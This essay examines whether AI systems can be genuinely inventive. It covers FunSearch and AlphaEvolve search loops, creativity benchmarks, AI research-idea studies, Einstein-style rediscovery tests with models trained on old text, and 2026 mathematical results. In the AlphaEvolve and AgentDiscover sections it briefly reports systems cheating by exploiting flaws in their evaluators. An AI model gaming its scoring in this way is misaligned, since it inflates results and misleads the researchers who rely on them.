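The premise that such systems can "only recombine" is also vague about what they recombine. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity is a new arrangement of German words and familiar mathematical symbols. Every invention is recombination in that sense, so a system limited to it could still invent anything. A system that could only recombine whole theories would be unable to make many inventions, but nobody has shown that language models are limited in that way.

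Human inventors recombine too. Darwin joined Malthus's ideas about population to what he knew about breeding and fossils. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined which earlier works each of 17.9 million scientific papers cited together. Papers that combined mostly conventional pairs of sources with a few unusual ones were the most likely to become highly cited, at about twice the average rate. This suggests that inventors can achieve a lot by recombining ideas. It doesn't show that Einstein only recombined ideas, and citations measure influence better than transformation.

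### How generating and checking finds new things

A system can produce something new even if most of its ideas are poor, as long as it can tell which ones are good. FunSearch is an early example that uses a language model. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

A cap set is a collection of points on a grid with three positions in each dimension, chosen so that no three of the points are in a line. (Lines can wrap around the edges of the grid.) The problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions the grid has nine points and the answer is four. In eight dimensions it has 6,561 points, and the number of possibilities is around 3<sup>1,600</sup>, far too many to try. FunSearch works as follows:

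1. The researchers write an evaluator, which runs a program and scores the result. Here the score is the size of the cap set, and the evaluator rejects any set with three points in a line.
2. They write most of a program that builds a set one point at a time, always adding the highest-priority point that doesn't break the rule. They leave out the short function that decides each point's priority.
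3. FunSearch picks two of the better priority functions found so far, puts them in order of score, and asks a language model to write the next one in the series.
4. The evaluator runs the new function. FunSearch discards it if it fails and stores it with its score if it works.
5. FunSearch repeats the last two steps about a million times. It keeps several separate populations of functions, and from time to time it replaces the worst half of them with copies of good functions from the others, so that the whole search doesn't get stuck on one mediocre idea.

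The search began with a function that gave every point the same priority and ended with one that built a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496. People could learn from the result because it was a readable program. In related work on how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions, the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs, restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, and got a better result. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes a remark about FunSearch's solutions: "When I study them, I learn something."

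The language model was Codey, a fast coding model, and *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) stresses that it had no special training in mathematics. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the results did not depend much on which model they used. Much of FunSearch's inventiveness therefore came from the loop, the evaluator and the partly written program. This is evidence that a system can make discoveries without much general ability, although people had supplied the problem and part of the solution.

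#### Why the checker matters so much

Suppose that one candidate in a million is a real breakthrough and a system generates five million of them independently. The chance that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>5,000,000</sup> ≈ 99.3%

On average it finds five breakthroughs. If the checker never makes a mistake, it passes only those five. But if it wrongly passes one bad candidate in a thousand, it also passes about 5,000 bad ones. An expert who needed an hour for each candidate would then take about two and a half working years to check them all and pick out the breakthroughs.

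Generating more candidates doesn't help with this, because the good and bad ones that pass increase together. If p is the share of candidates that are good and f is the share of bad ones that the checker passes, and the checker always passes good ones, then the share of passing candidates that are good is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. With the figures above, the share is 0.1%. To raise it to half, the checker's error rate has to fall to about one in a million. Adding a second checker with the same error rate would do this, but only if it made its mistakes on different candidates.

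Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in computer programming. They had language models write programs repeatedly until one passed a standard set of tests, then ran more thorough tests on that program. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first tests but failed the second. Some of these models were so unreliable that even with unlimited attempts they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers penalized faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A proof checker such as Lean avoids the problem because it doesn't pass false proofs.

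Without an automatic checker, people have to sort the candidate solutions. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), one group used AI and then human experts to go through 700 problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that a database listed as open, and resolved only 13. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight had already been published. *FrontierMath Erdős* verified every solution formally instead. Each attempt costs $300 and 3% succeed, so a solution costs about $10,000, and 63 of the 68 problems remain unsolved.

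The calculation above also assumes a blind search, but FunSearch does much better because it builds on partial successes. Suppose a breakthrough needs three improvements, and the model has a 1% chance of finding each one on any attempt. Its chance of finding all three in a single attempt is one in a million. If each improvement raises the evaluator's score, the model can find them one at a time, which takes about 300 attempts on average.

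Generate-and-check search works only if the intermediate steps also score well. When Copernicus proposed his system, it did not predict the positions of the planets much better than the old one, so a score based on predictions would have given little reason to keep it. Such a search could therefore be excellent at improving a theory and still miss the kind of change Wolf cares about, unless someone finds a way to score how promising an unfinished idea is.

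#### AlphaEvolve and its successors

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, applies the same method on a larger scale. FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole programs of several hundred lines. It needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Unlike FunSearch, it also benefits from better language models, so general ability does help with this kind of invention.

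AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. Mathematicians had been looking for this small improvement for 56 years.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. In one case AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved that it worked, and a third translated the proof into Lean. The researchers concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics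 but that nobody has taken the time to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that require genuinely new, deep insights.

Their experiments also show how much people contributed. AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. On one geometrical problem, it failed to match the best known construction until the researchers told it that a construction of that size was possible. It then found several. An inventor working on an open problem usually has no such information. Setting up a problem took a few hours on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in the evaluator.

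People also decide how FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) gives this decision to an AI agent. The agent has a database of everything it has tried, and it chooses which earlier attempts to build on, runs its own experiments and decides when to change direction. When it gets stuck, a new agent takes over with the same database but without the old agent's train of thought, which makes an improvement more likely. AgentDiscover's programs would have come first against the human competitors in seven past programming contests. It also matched or beat rival systems using the same language model on eleven other tasks, so the gain came from how it searched.

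Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier research rewarded cheating. On a signal-processing task, AgentDiscover scored 0.93 with the original evaluator and 0.79 with a corrected one. They state that their system works only where a program can score each candidate automatically. People still set the objective for the agent's search.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied whether such systems come up with new ideas or only adjust old ones. They recorded 121 runs of four systems, containing more than 10,000 programs, and classified every change. The most common change was adjusting a number. Changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score, but the systems made them less often. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

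The researchers also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard optimisation method to adjust only the numbers in them. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program did at least as well as the best program from the full run. Most of the later progress on these tasks was therefore tuning, and any new structure had appeared earlier.

This is fairly good evidence that these systems mainly explore. But each run had only 100 rounds, compared with FunSearch's million samples, and the models were not the strongest of 2026. Human research would probably look similar if someone recorded every draft, since most scientists spend far more time adjusting details than having new ideas.

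### Intelligence and creativity in people

If general ability brings inventiveness, more intelligent people should on average be more inventive. Psychologists have tested a version of this many times, usually by comparing IQ scores with scores on tests of divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for a brick. In 2005 Kyung Hee Kim combined 21 studies with about 45,000 participants and found an average correlation of 0.17. In 2021 Anne Gerwig and colleagues combined 112 studies and found an average correlation of 0.25. If the correlation is 0.25, intelligence accounts for about 6% of the variation in creativity scores (0.25² ≈ 0.06), and people two standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would on average score only half a standard deviation above the mean in creativity.

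According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence matters for creativity up to an IQ of about 120 and makes little difference after that. Kim found no support for it, because the correlation between the two was about the same above and below 120. In 2013 Emanuel Jauk and colleagues tested 297 people without fixing the threshold in advance. They found a threshold at an IQ of about 100 for producing a couple of original ideas and another at about 120 for producing many. But they found no threshold for creative achievements, which continued to rise with intelligence. In 2020 Selina Weiss and colleagues found no convincing evidence of any threshold.

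The evidence on real inventions links inventiveness more strongly to intelligence. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began in 1971, follows people who scored exceptionally well on a university entrance test before they were 13. By about age 50, 1,650 of them, all from the top 1% in mathematical ability, had 681 patents between them. About 1% of American adults hold a patent. At most 41% of this group can have held one, so most had none. Even within the top 1%, the highest scorers were considerably more likely to have a patent than the lowest scorers. The difference remained among people with the same level of degree, so better access to advanced degrees doesn't fully explain it.

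This counts against Wolf's suggestion that being good at school has little to do with being inventive, though a test at 12 is far from perfect. When the psychologist Lewis Terman searched for the most gifted children in California in the 1920s, his study tested and rejected William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both later won Nobel Prizes in physics.

None of this easily applies to machines. Abilities may go together in people because they share causes, such as a healthy brain or good schooling, but developers can improve one ability in a machine without improving the others. For example, people who are quick at arithmetic tend to be better at reasoning too, but a pocket calculator is far quicker than any person and cannot reason at all.

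A correlation can also understate the importance of a trait that hardly varies among the people studied. A survey of licensed drivers might find little relation between eyesight and driving skill because almost all of them see well enough, even though driving requires sight. Similarly, everyone in the creativity studies could remember last week and had interests of their own, so the studies cannot show how inventive a very intelligent system would be without such memory or interests.

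But the weak correlation gives little reason to doubt that AI can be inventive. It comes mostly from tests in which people have a few minutes to think of ideas and nobody checks whether the ideas work. A machine can generate a million ideas and test each one with an evaluator, so it could make discoveries even if its typical idea were worse than a person's.

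## Tests of inventiveness: creativity scores, research ideas and rediscovery

Researchers have given language models the same quick creativity tests that psychologists give people. One common test is the Divergent Association Task (DAT), in which people name ten words as different from each other as possible. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) allowed only single English nouns, with no proper names or technical terms. Participants took about two minutes on average.

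A program scores the answers using word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a list of a few hundred numbers, which depend on the other words that tend to appear near it in a huge collection of text. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, if one thinks of each list as an arrow. It is close to 1 for words that people use in the same way and close to 0 for unrelated words. The score is

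100 × the average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of words

Suppose a list starts with *hammer*, *justice* and *ocean*, and the similarities between the three pairs are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The distances are then 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, which average 0.85 and give a score of 85. If *justice* were replaced by *nail*, with a similarity of 0.60 to *hammer* and 0.10 to *ocean*, the score would fall to 70. A full list of ten words has 45 pairs.

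*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of many language models with those of 100,000 people. GPT-4 beat the human average, and Google's Gemini Pro roughly equalled it. But the top half of the people had a higher average than any model, and the top tenth were even further ahead. At its most random setting, GPT-4 still beat more than two-fifths of the top half, because its average of 85.6 was higher than 72% of all the human scores.

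These models are old, as GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the newest date from June 2025. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) tested 55 models, which averaged 81.1, against 78.4 for people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used a human average of 80.9 from 26,585 people. Hubert's participants averaged 77.0. The human averages differ by up to 3.9 points, which is more than the 2.7-point gap between the average model and the average person in Schapiro's study. Neither of the newer papers compares models with the top tenth of people.

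Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models scored higher, but each increase in size helped less than the last. Their fitted curve turns downward above roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), though a curve of that shape has to turn down somewhere. They also found diminishing returns when the models wrote film plot summaries.

A high score is weak evidence of creativity in a machine. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that chooses words by their distance in the embeddings, and it scored 94.1, far above the average for either people or language models. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found that leading models scored lower than two baselines with no creative ability. They attribute this to the test not requiring the words to be appropriate. In their own version, the words must also relate to a cue, and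 smaller models often did best.

### Whether the scores predict real invention

In people, DAT scores correlate at about 0.3 to 0.5 with scores on the Alternative Uses Test, in which people list uses for a brick. Schapiro and colleagues cite two reviews in which Alternative Uses scores correlated at only 0.17 to 0.22 with people's self-reported creative achievements. If the DAT were related to achievement only through the Alternative Uses Test, its correlation with achievement would be at most about 0.11 (0.51 × 0.22), which would account for about 1% of the variation in achievement.

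Long-term studies have had mixed results. The psychologist Paul Torrance began testing schoolchildren in Minnesota in 1958 with a longer set of creativity tests. When Runco and colleagues followed up some of them fifty years later, the scores were moderately related to personal achievements but not to publicly recognised ones. Scores on the mathematics test that Stanley gave to 12-year-olds, however, did predict patents. So these creativity tests are weak predictors of who will invent something, and they may be even weaker for machines.

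Schapiro and colleagues checked what the scores predict in language models. They also compared several creativity benchmarks with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning that they used to measure general ability.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Creative writing, by users' votes | 0.87 |
| EQ-Bench | Creative writing, by an AI judge | 0.77 |
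| Kombine | Joining unrelated concepts | 0.61 |
| Mazur | Stories that must include set elements | 0.47 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Research ideas from a single keyword | 0.18 |
| NoveltyBench | Variety and quality of repeated answers | −0.32 |
| Hivemind | Variety of repeated answers | −0.59 |

More capable models are therefore much better at creative writing, only slightly better at research ideas, and worse at giving varied answers. This is some evidence that creativity is not a single ability that rises with general capability. The low figure for research ideas may partly reflect the scoring, because other AI models judge the ideas and the total score includes clarity and feasibility as well as originality.

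The DAT predicted creative writing even after Schapiro and colleagues controlled for general ability. None of the word tests, including the DAT, predicted the variety of a model's answers, and none predicted research ideas after the same control. Only 20 to 22 models had all the scores needed for the research-idea comparison, so it could have missed a small or moderate correlation.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

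Expert judges can assess research ideas more directly. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, to write one idea each. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the same number on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in a similar style to hide who had written them, and 79 researchers reviewed them blind.

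| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher on novelty, though the overall scores were close. The human ideas were not the researchers' best, since most had thought of their idea on the spot and on average rated it only slightly better than their typical idea. The experiment therefore compares AI with the typical ideas of working specialists, a much lower standard than the most inventive people.

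In a 2025 follow-up by the same team, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas, assigned at random. They could change details of the experiments but not the idea. They wrote short papers on the results, 24 from AI ideas and 19 from human ones, and 58 reviewers scored the papers blind. The average overall score fell from about 5.4 to 3.4 for the AI ideas and from about 4.6 to 4.0 for the human ideas.

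Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, and a proposal can sound novel because earlier researchers saw that the approach was hopeless. Some of the fall could also be statistical, since ideas with unusually high first scores probably had some luck and tend to score lower the second time even if nothing is wrong with them. The final scores avoid this problem, but with only 43 projects a gap of 0.6 could easily be chance. The follow-up is good evidence that the AI's early lead was not real, but only weak evidence that its ideas were worse.

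Reviewers can also mistake copying for novelty. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look specifically for borrowed material in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without credit.

The AI models in these experiments date from around 2024, and agents can now both propose research and carry it out. *EurekaBench* (2026) has 26 long tasks in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics. In one, physics models of how heat and particles move inside a fusion reactor give different predictions of how much power the same reactor will produce. The agent runs experiments, proposes a mechanism and receives scores for predictive accuracy and for how many of 306 scientific insights its mechanisms support. The agents predicted more accurately than human scientists but scored far lower on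 insights, because the agents concentrated on improving their predictions.

This resembles the problem with Copernicus's system, whose value lay more in its explanations than in its predictions. However, experts wrote the list of insights in advance, so an agent that found a different one might get no credit.

### Why similar ideas are a problem

Si and colleagues also had their AI system generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 were not near-duplicates. Such repetition removes much of the advantage of being able to produce ideas almost without limit. If one distinct idea in a thousand led to a breakthrough, 4,000 distinct ideas would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one, compared with about 18% for 200.

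Models reuse the same words even when the task is to be different. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, GPT-4 included *microscope* in 70% of its lists, and a later version included *ocean* in more than 90%. People's most common word was *car*, at 1.4%. Newer models are no less repetitive. In Schapiro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 had the highest average score but used *quasar* in 39 of its 40 lists, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used *justice* in all 40.

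This comparison is partly unfair to the models. The human lists come from 100,000 different people, while each model writes all of its lists without seeing its earlier ones. One person who forgot each attempt would probably repeat words too. Developers can reduce this repetition by showing a model its earlier ideas, as AgentDiscover's database does.

The similarity between different models is harder to explain away. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues had 25 models write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest compared it to a weaver. Using several companies' models may therefore add less variety than using several people.

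Post-training, which teaches models to follow instructions, seems to be one cause. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after it. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. The training improved the typical answer but made the answers more alike, which is reasonable for a chatbot but hinders a search for new ideas.

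AI can also make people's ideas more alike. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to each other.

### The Einstein Test

Rediscovery tests are meant to measure the ability to make a great discovery, which a test that asks for a list of ten words cannot measure. Testers give an AI only what people knew before a historic discovery and see whether it makes the discovery too. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, as Zhang (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses another version, in which the knowledge stops in 1901 and the goal is special relativity, which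 Einstein published in 1905. In May 2026 Hassabis said that current systems "clearly can't" pass such a test, according to Mentat's *The Einstein test*.

The 1901 and 1911 versions test different things. By 1901 physicists had two successful theories that conflicted. In Newton's mechanics, speeds add up, so a person running towards a lamp should meet its light faster than a person standing still. But Maxwell's equations gave light a single fixed speed. A model with a 1901 cutoff would have to identify the mistaken assumption that time is the same for everyone. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and argued that a person in free fall feels no gravity. A model with a 1911 cutoff would start with both ideas and would mainly have to find the mathematics that joins them, which Grossmann helped Einstein find.

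David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues published a fuller protocol in May 2026, also under the name Einstein Test:

1. The developers give the testing team the system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen. It assembles all the knowledge available before the breakthrough and removes anything later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test, and the testers make sure that it has had no other source of knowledge, apart from any simulations of the physical world that the committee provides.
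3. The testing team describes the unsolved problems of the time, without pointing to the clues that turned out to matter.
4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it requests an experiment that scientists did or could have done at the time, they supply the data. Otherwise they tell it that the experiment is not feasible, and it can design another approach, which the experts then have to carry out.
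5. The test ends when the system says that it has succeeded, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. It passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The fourth step is the most useful addition to Hassabis's proposal, because a system that could only read could not follow up its own hypotheses. The last step has a flaw, at least for special relativity. A system might count as formally equivalent to Einstein if it found the right equations but, like Lorentz, kept the ether and universal time, which relativity discarded.

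Benrimoh and colleagues let whoever runs the test set the time limit and the number of breakthroughs. A test can also give partial credit. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) does this for rediscovery by breaking the main finding of the original paper into smaller discoveries.

### Models that know only old text

A few small teams have trained models on old text alone, though none has yet carried out the full protocol. Zhang reports on the most direct attempt, in which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on pre-1900 text and gave it observations that led to quantum mechanics and relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in packets. But it did not develop the idea, and in most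 of its answers it imitated the language of old physics books without understanding the physics.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's theory of computation. In an early experiment, they showed models of this kind examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked for new programs. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few very simple ones. In the best example, talkie received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the decoding function. This is a small but real generalisation, since the model's training text predates digital computers.

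In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a model trained on English text that ends just before the First World War. They compared all three models, before any training as chatbots, on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing would score about 25%. All three are far too weak for their failure to find relativity to be much evidence about AI in general.

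| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, which puts the older models at a disadvantage. Levine and colleagues found that removing them roughly halved the gap between talkie and an otherwise identical model trained on modern web text. Even so, a person who scored 37% on this test would be unlikely to revolutionise physics.

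Some researchers think stronger models would fail too. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from known rules, induction finds a rule that fits many observations, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too few relevant observations to find general relativity by induction, and could not have deduced its axioms because they were the starting point. Zahavy concludes that Einstein must have used abduction, and believes language models are structurally incapable of it. Huxiu's commentary also predicts failure, arguing that a model would keep looking for solutions within the old physics, could not tell which strange hypothesis deserved years of work, and would have no desire of its own to question the foundations.

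Zahavy is probably right that general relativity did not come from fitting data. But Einstein had a theoretical conflict to resolve, because gravity acts instantly in Newton's theory but nothing can travel faster than light in special relativity. A model can read about that conflict, propose ways to resolve it and check each one for consistency. Whether it would propose the right one is an empirical question, and testing the present old-text models cannot settle it because they are also very poor at deduction.

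### Leaks, hints and the shortage of old text

Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult. An old book may have a modern introduction, and a library may have recorded the wrong publication date. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection to remove such material, but talkie still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Hla's first version included some text from after 1900, according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter version.

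Later knowledge can also leak in during post-training. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and found that this inevitably gave talkie some modern habits. An earlier version had started to write in the style of web articles made of numbered lists. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this by training TypewriterLM on answers that used only words from the old source documents, plus a short list of common words such as "the". *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget everything after 1901 does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it relates only indirectly to the question.

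Testers can also give away part of the answer in how they pose the problem. Hla gave his model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who cannot tell gravity from acceleration, which was one of the main insights behind general relativity. Benrimoh and colleagues warn against such hints, but one of their examples contains one. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, which nobody had observed in 1905 and physicists first confirmed in 1938. Even a neutral question implies that an answer exists, which Einstein could not know. This can matter a lot, as AlphaEvolve's results suggest: it failed on a geometrical problem until its users told it that a solution was possible.

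The shortage of old text is the hardest problem to fix. TypewriterLM learned from 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and talkie from 260 billion, while Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. Very little of the old text is physics. Papers of the Royal Society, a British scientific academy, make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's collection, although the collection's books include some science. Both collections are mainly in English, but many of the papers important to relativity were in German or French.

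The quality is also poor, because software makes many mistakes when it reads scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on such text performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as good as the original 2022 ChatGPT, which could not do research-level physics either.

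Reinforcement learning might make up for some of the missing text. A model could practise mathematics with a proof checker, for instance, without learning anything about the twentieth century. Practising physics in a simulator would be riskier, because the simulator has to include some laws of motion. Newton's could mislead the model, and Einstein's would give it the answer.

Almost no human could pass the test. Thousands of physicists had access to roughly the same information as Einstein in 1905, and he alone published the full theory, though Henri Poincaré came close. So a failure would show that a system had not matched Einstein on that problem, but would be very little evidence of whether it matched an ordinary scientist. A series of easier cases would be more informative, such as natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both found, and minor results that several people published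 in the same year. Success at relativity would still be impressive if the testers could rule out leaks and hints, and had not run the system thousands of times and kept the best answer.

### Tests that need no old model

Testers can use a strong modern model if the answer is missing from its training text or hard to recognise. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without technical vocabulary. This removes the obvious cues, but a model that knows the discovery well might still recognise it, as a physicist would recognise relativity in a story about trains and clocks.

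Another option is to test an AI in an invented world with its own hidden laws. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests combining such worlds with historical tests. If an AI finds simple laws in invented worlds but makes no comparable discovery in the real one, the remaining laws of physics may be too complex or too hard to test. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues ran a similar test on a specialised model of planetary orbits, using several simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different, wrong law for each system. This supports the worry that a model can predict well but understand poorly, though a model built only for orbits is very different from a general-purpose agent that can write equations and test them.

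Unpublished research is the most natural source of new problems. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent about ten years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. These pieces build a shell like the head of a virus but need a tail to get into a cell. Penadés and his colleagues found that the pieces take tails from many different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. Before publishing the result, the team gave the question and some background to Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and criticise hypotheses. In February 2025 Penadés announced that the system had produced five hypotheses in two days, and that the one it ranked first matched the team's answer.

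The system did not have access to the answer, but it did have much of the work that led to it. In 2023 the team had published a paper showing that the pieces of DNA steal virus tails, and they gave this paper to the system. The remaining step was to see that the tails could come from many kinds of virus. Penadés said that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system put them together. In Boden's terms this is combination, and it was valuable because specialists had taken years to reach the same conclusion. Still, the team had found the problem and knew that it had an answer. This is also a single case that became famous because the system succeeded, and scientists whose hypotheses it failed to find had less reason to publicize their results.

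*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends testing AI on problems that nobody has solved, and recording the question, the available information, the system's setup and the human contributions before the result is known. Independent experiments or a formal proof would then establish whether the answer is right. This removes the risk of leaked answers, and the record would show how much of the work people did. But such a test can take years in a field like microbiology, and it gives no result if the problem is too hard for everyone.

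## What AI systems discovered in 2026, judged as invention

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems. No model could have read the answers beforehand, so leaked answers are much less of a worry than in a rediscovery test. Selective reporting is a bigger worry. Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that companies announce their successes and often leave out how many attempts they made, what the attempts cost and how much people helped.

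He considers the First Proof project an exception. Working mathematicians give it research problems they have solved but never posted online. Four AI systems, using models public in late May, tried ten of these problems, and experts refereed the results. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. AI systems could therefore often solve ordinary research problems by the spring. The famous problems are better evidence of inventiveness, because very good mathematicians had already tried and failed to solve them.

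### Distances, maps and quantum games

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. Points placed one unit apart along a line have *n* − 1 pairs, and a well-chosen grid has somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has many more pairs than the grid. Under his conjecture, for any exponent above 1, the largest possible number of pairs is less than *n* to that power once *n* is big enough.

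An internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May. Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the researcher Lijie Chen simply gave the model the problem, and that it returned a several-page argument, which human experts checked. The model used algebraic number theory to build arrangements with roughly n<sup>1+ε</sup> pairs, where ε is about 10<sup>−38</sup>. The gain is very small, since n<sup>ε</sup> only reaches 2 when *n* has about 3 × 10<sup>37</sup> digits, but any fixed increase in the exponent refutes the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

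Aaronson suggests that the model may have picked a "medium-hanging" fruit that people had missed for accidental reasons. Most had been trying to prove Erdős right, and hardly any specialists in this kind of geometry know algebraic number theory. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, noted that the model relied on very substantial human mathematics. But he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

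So the tools were known, but using them here was not obvious to people who knew the field. The model's result also directly inspired Sawin and others, who within days refuted another old conjecture, about how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have. People did almost all of that later work.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move every point to a new place by adding and multiplying its coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map magnifies a tiny region, and is negative if the map also mirrors the region. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, the map is reversible, so two points can never land in the same place. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted an AI model's counterexample. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and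 very unsettling change’* that the map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place.

Checking the counterexample takes only a calculation, and a Lean check was complete by the next morning. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, accepted the result but wanted somebody to "tell a story" about why it is true. The counterexample alone is not enough to tell whether the model had a new idea about polynomial maps or searched through them very well.

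A proof that OpenAI released in August is easier to judge, because it continued the work of the computer scientist Henry Yuen, who then wrote about it. It concerns games in which two players who can't communicate, but who share entangled quantum particles, answer a referee's questions. If even perfect players sometimes lose one game, their chance of winning *n* games at once should fall as *n* grows. In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least polynomially, and OpenAI's model proved that it falls exponentially. For 100 games, that could be the difference between a chance of 1 in 100 and one of about 1 in 38,000 (0.9<sup>100</sup>).

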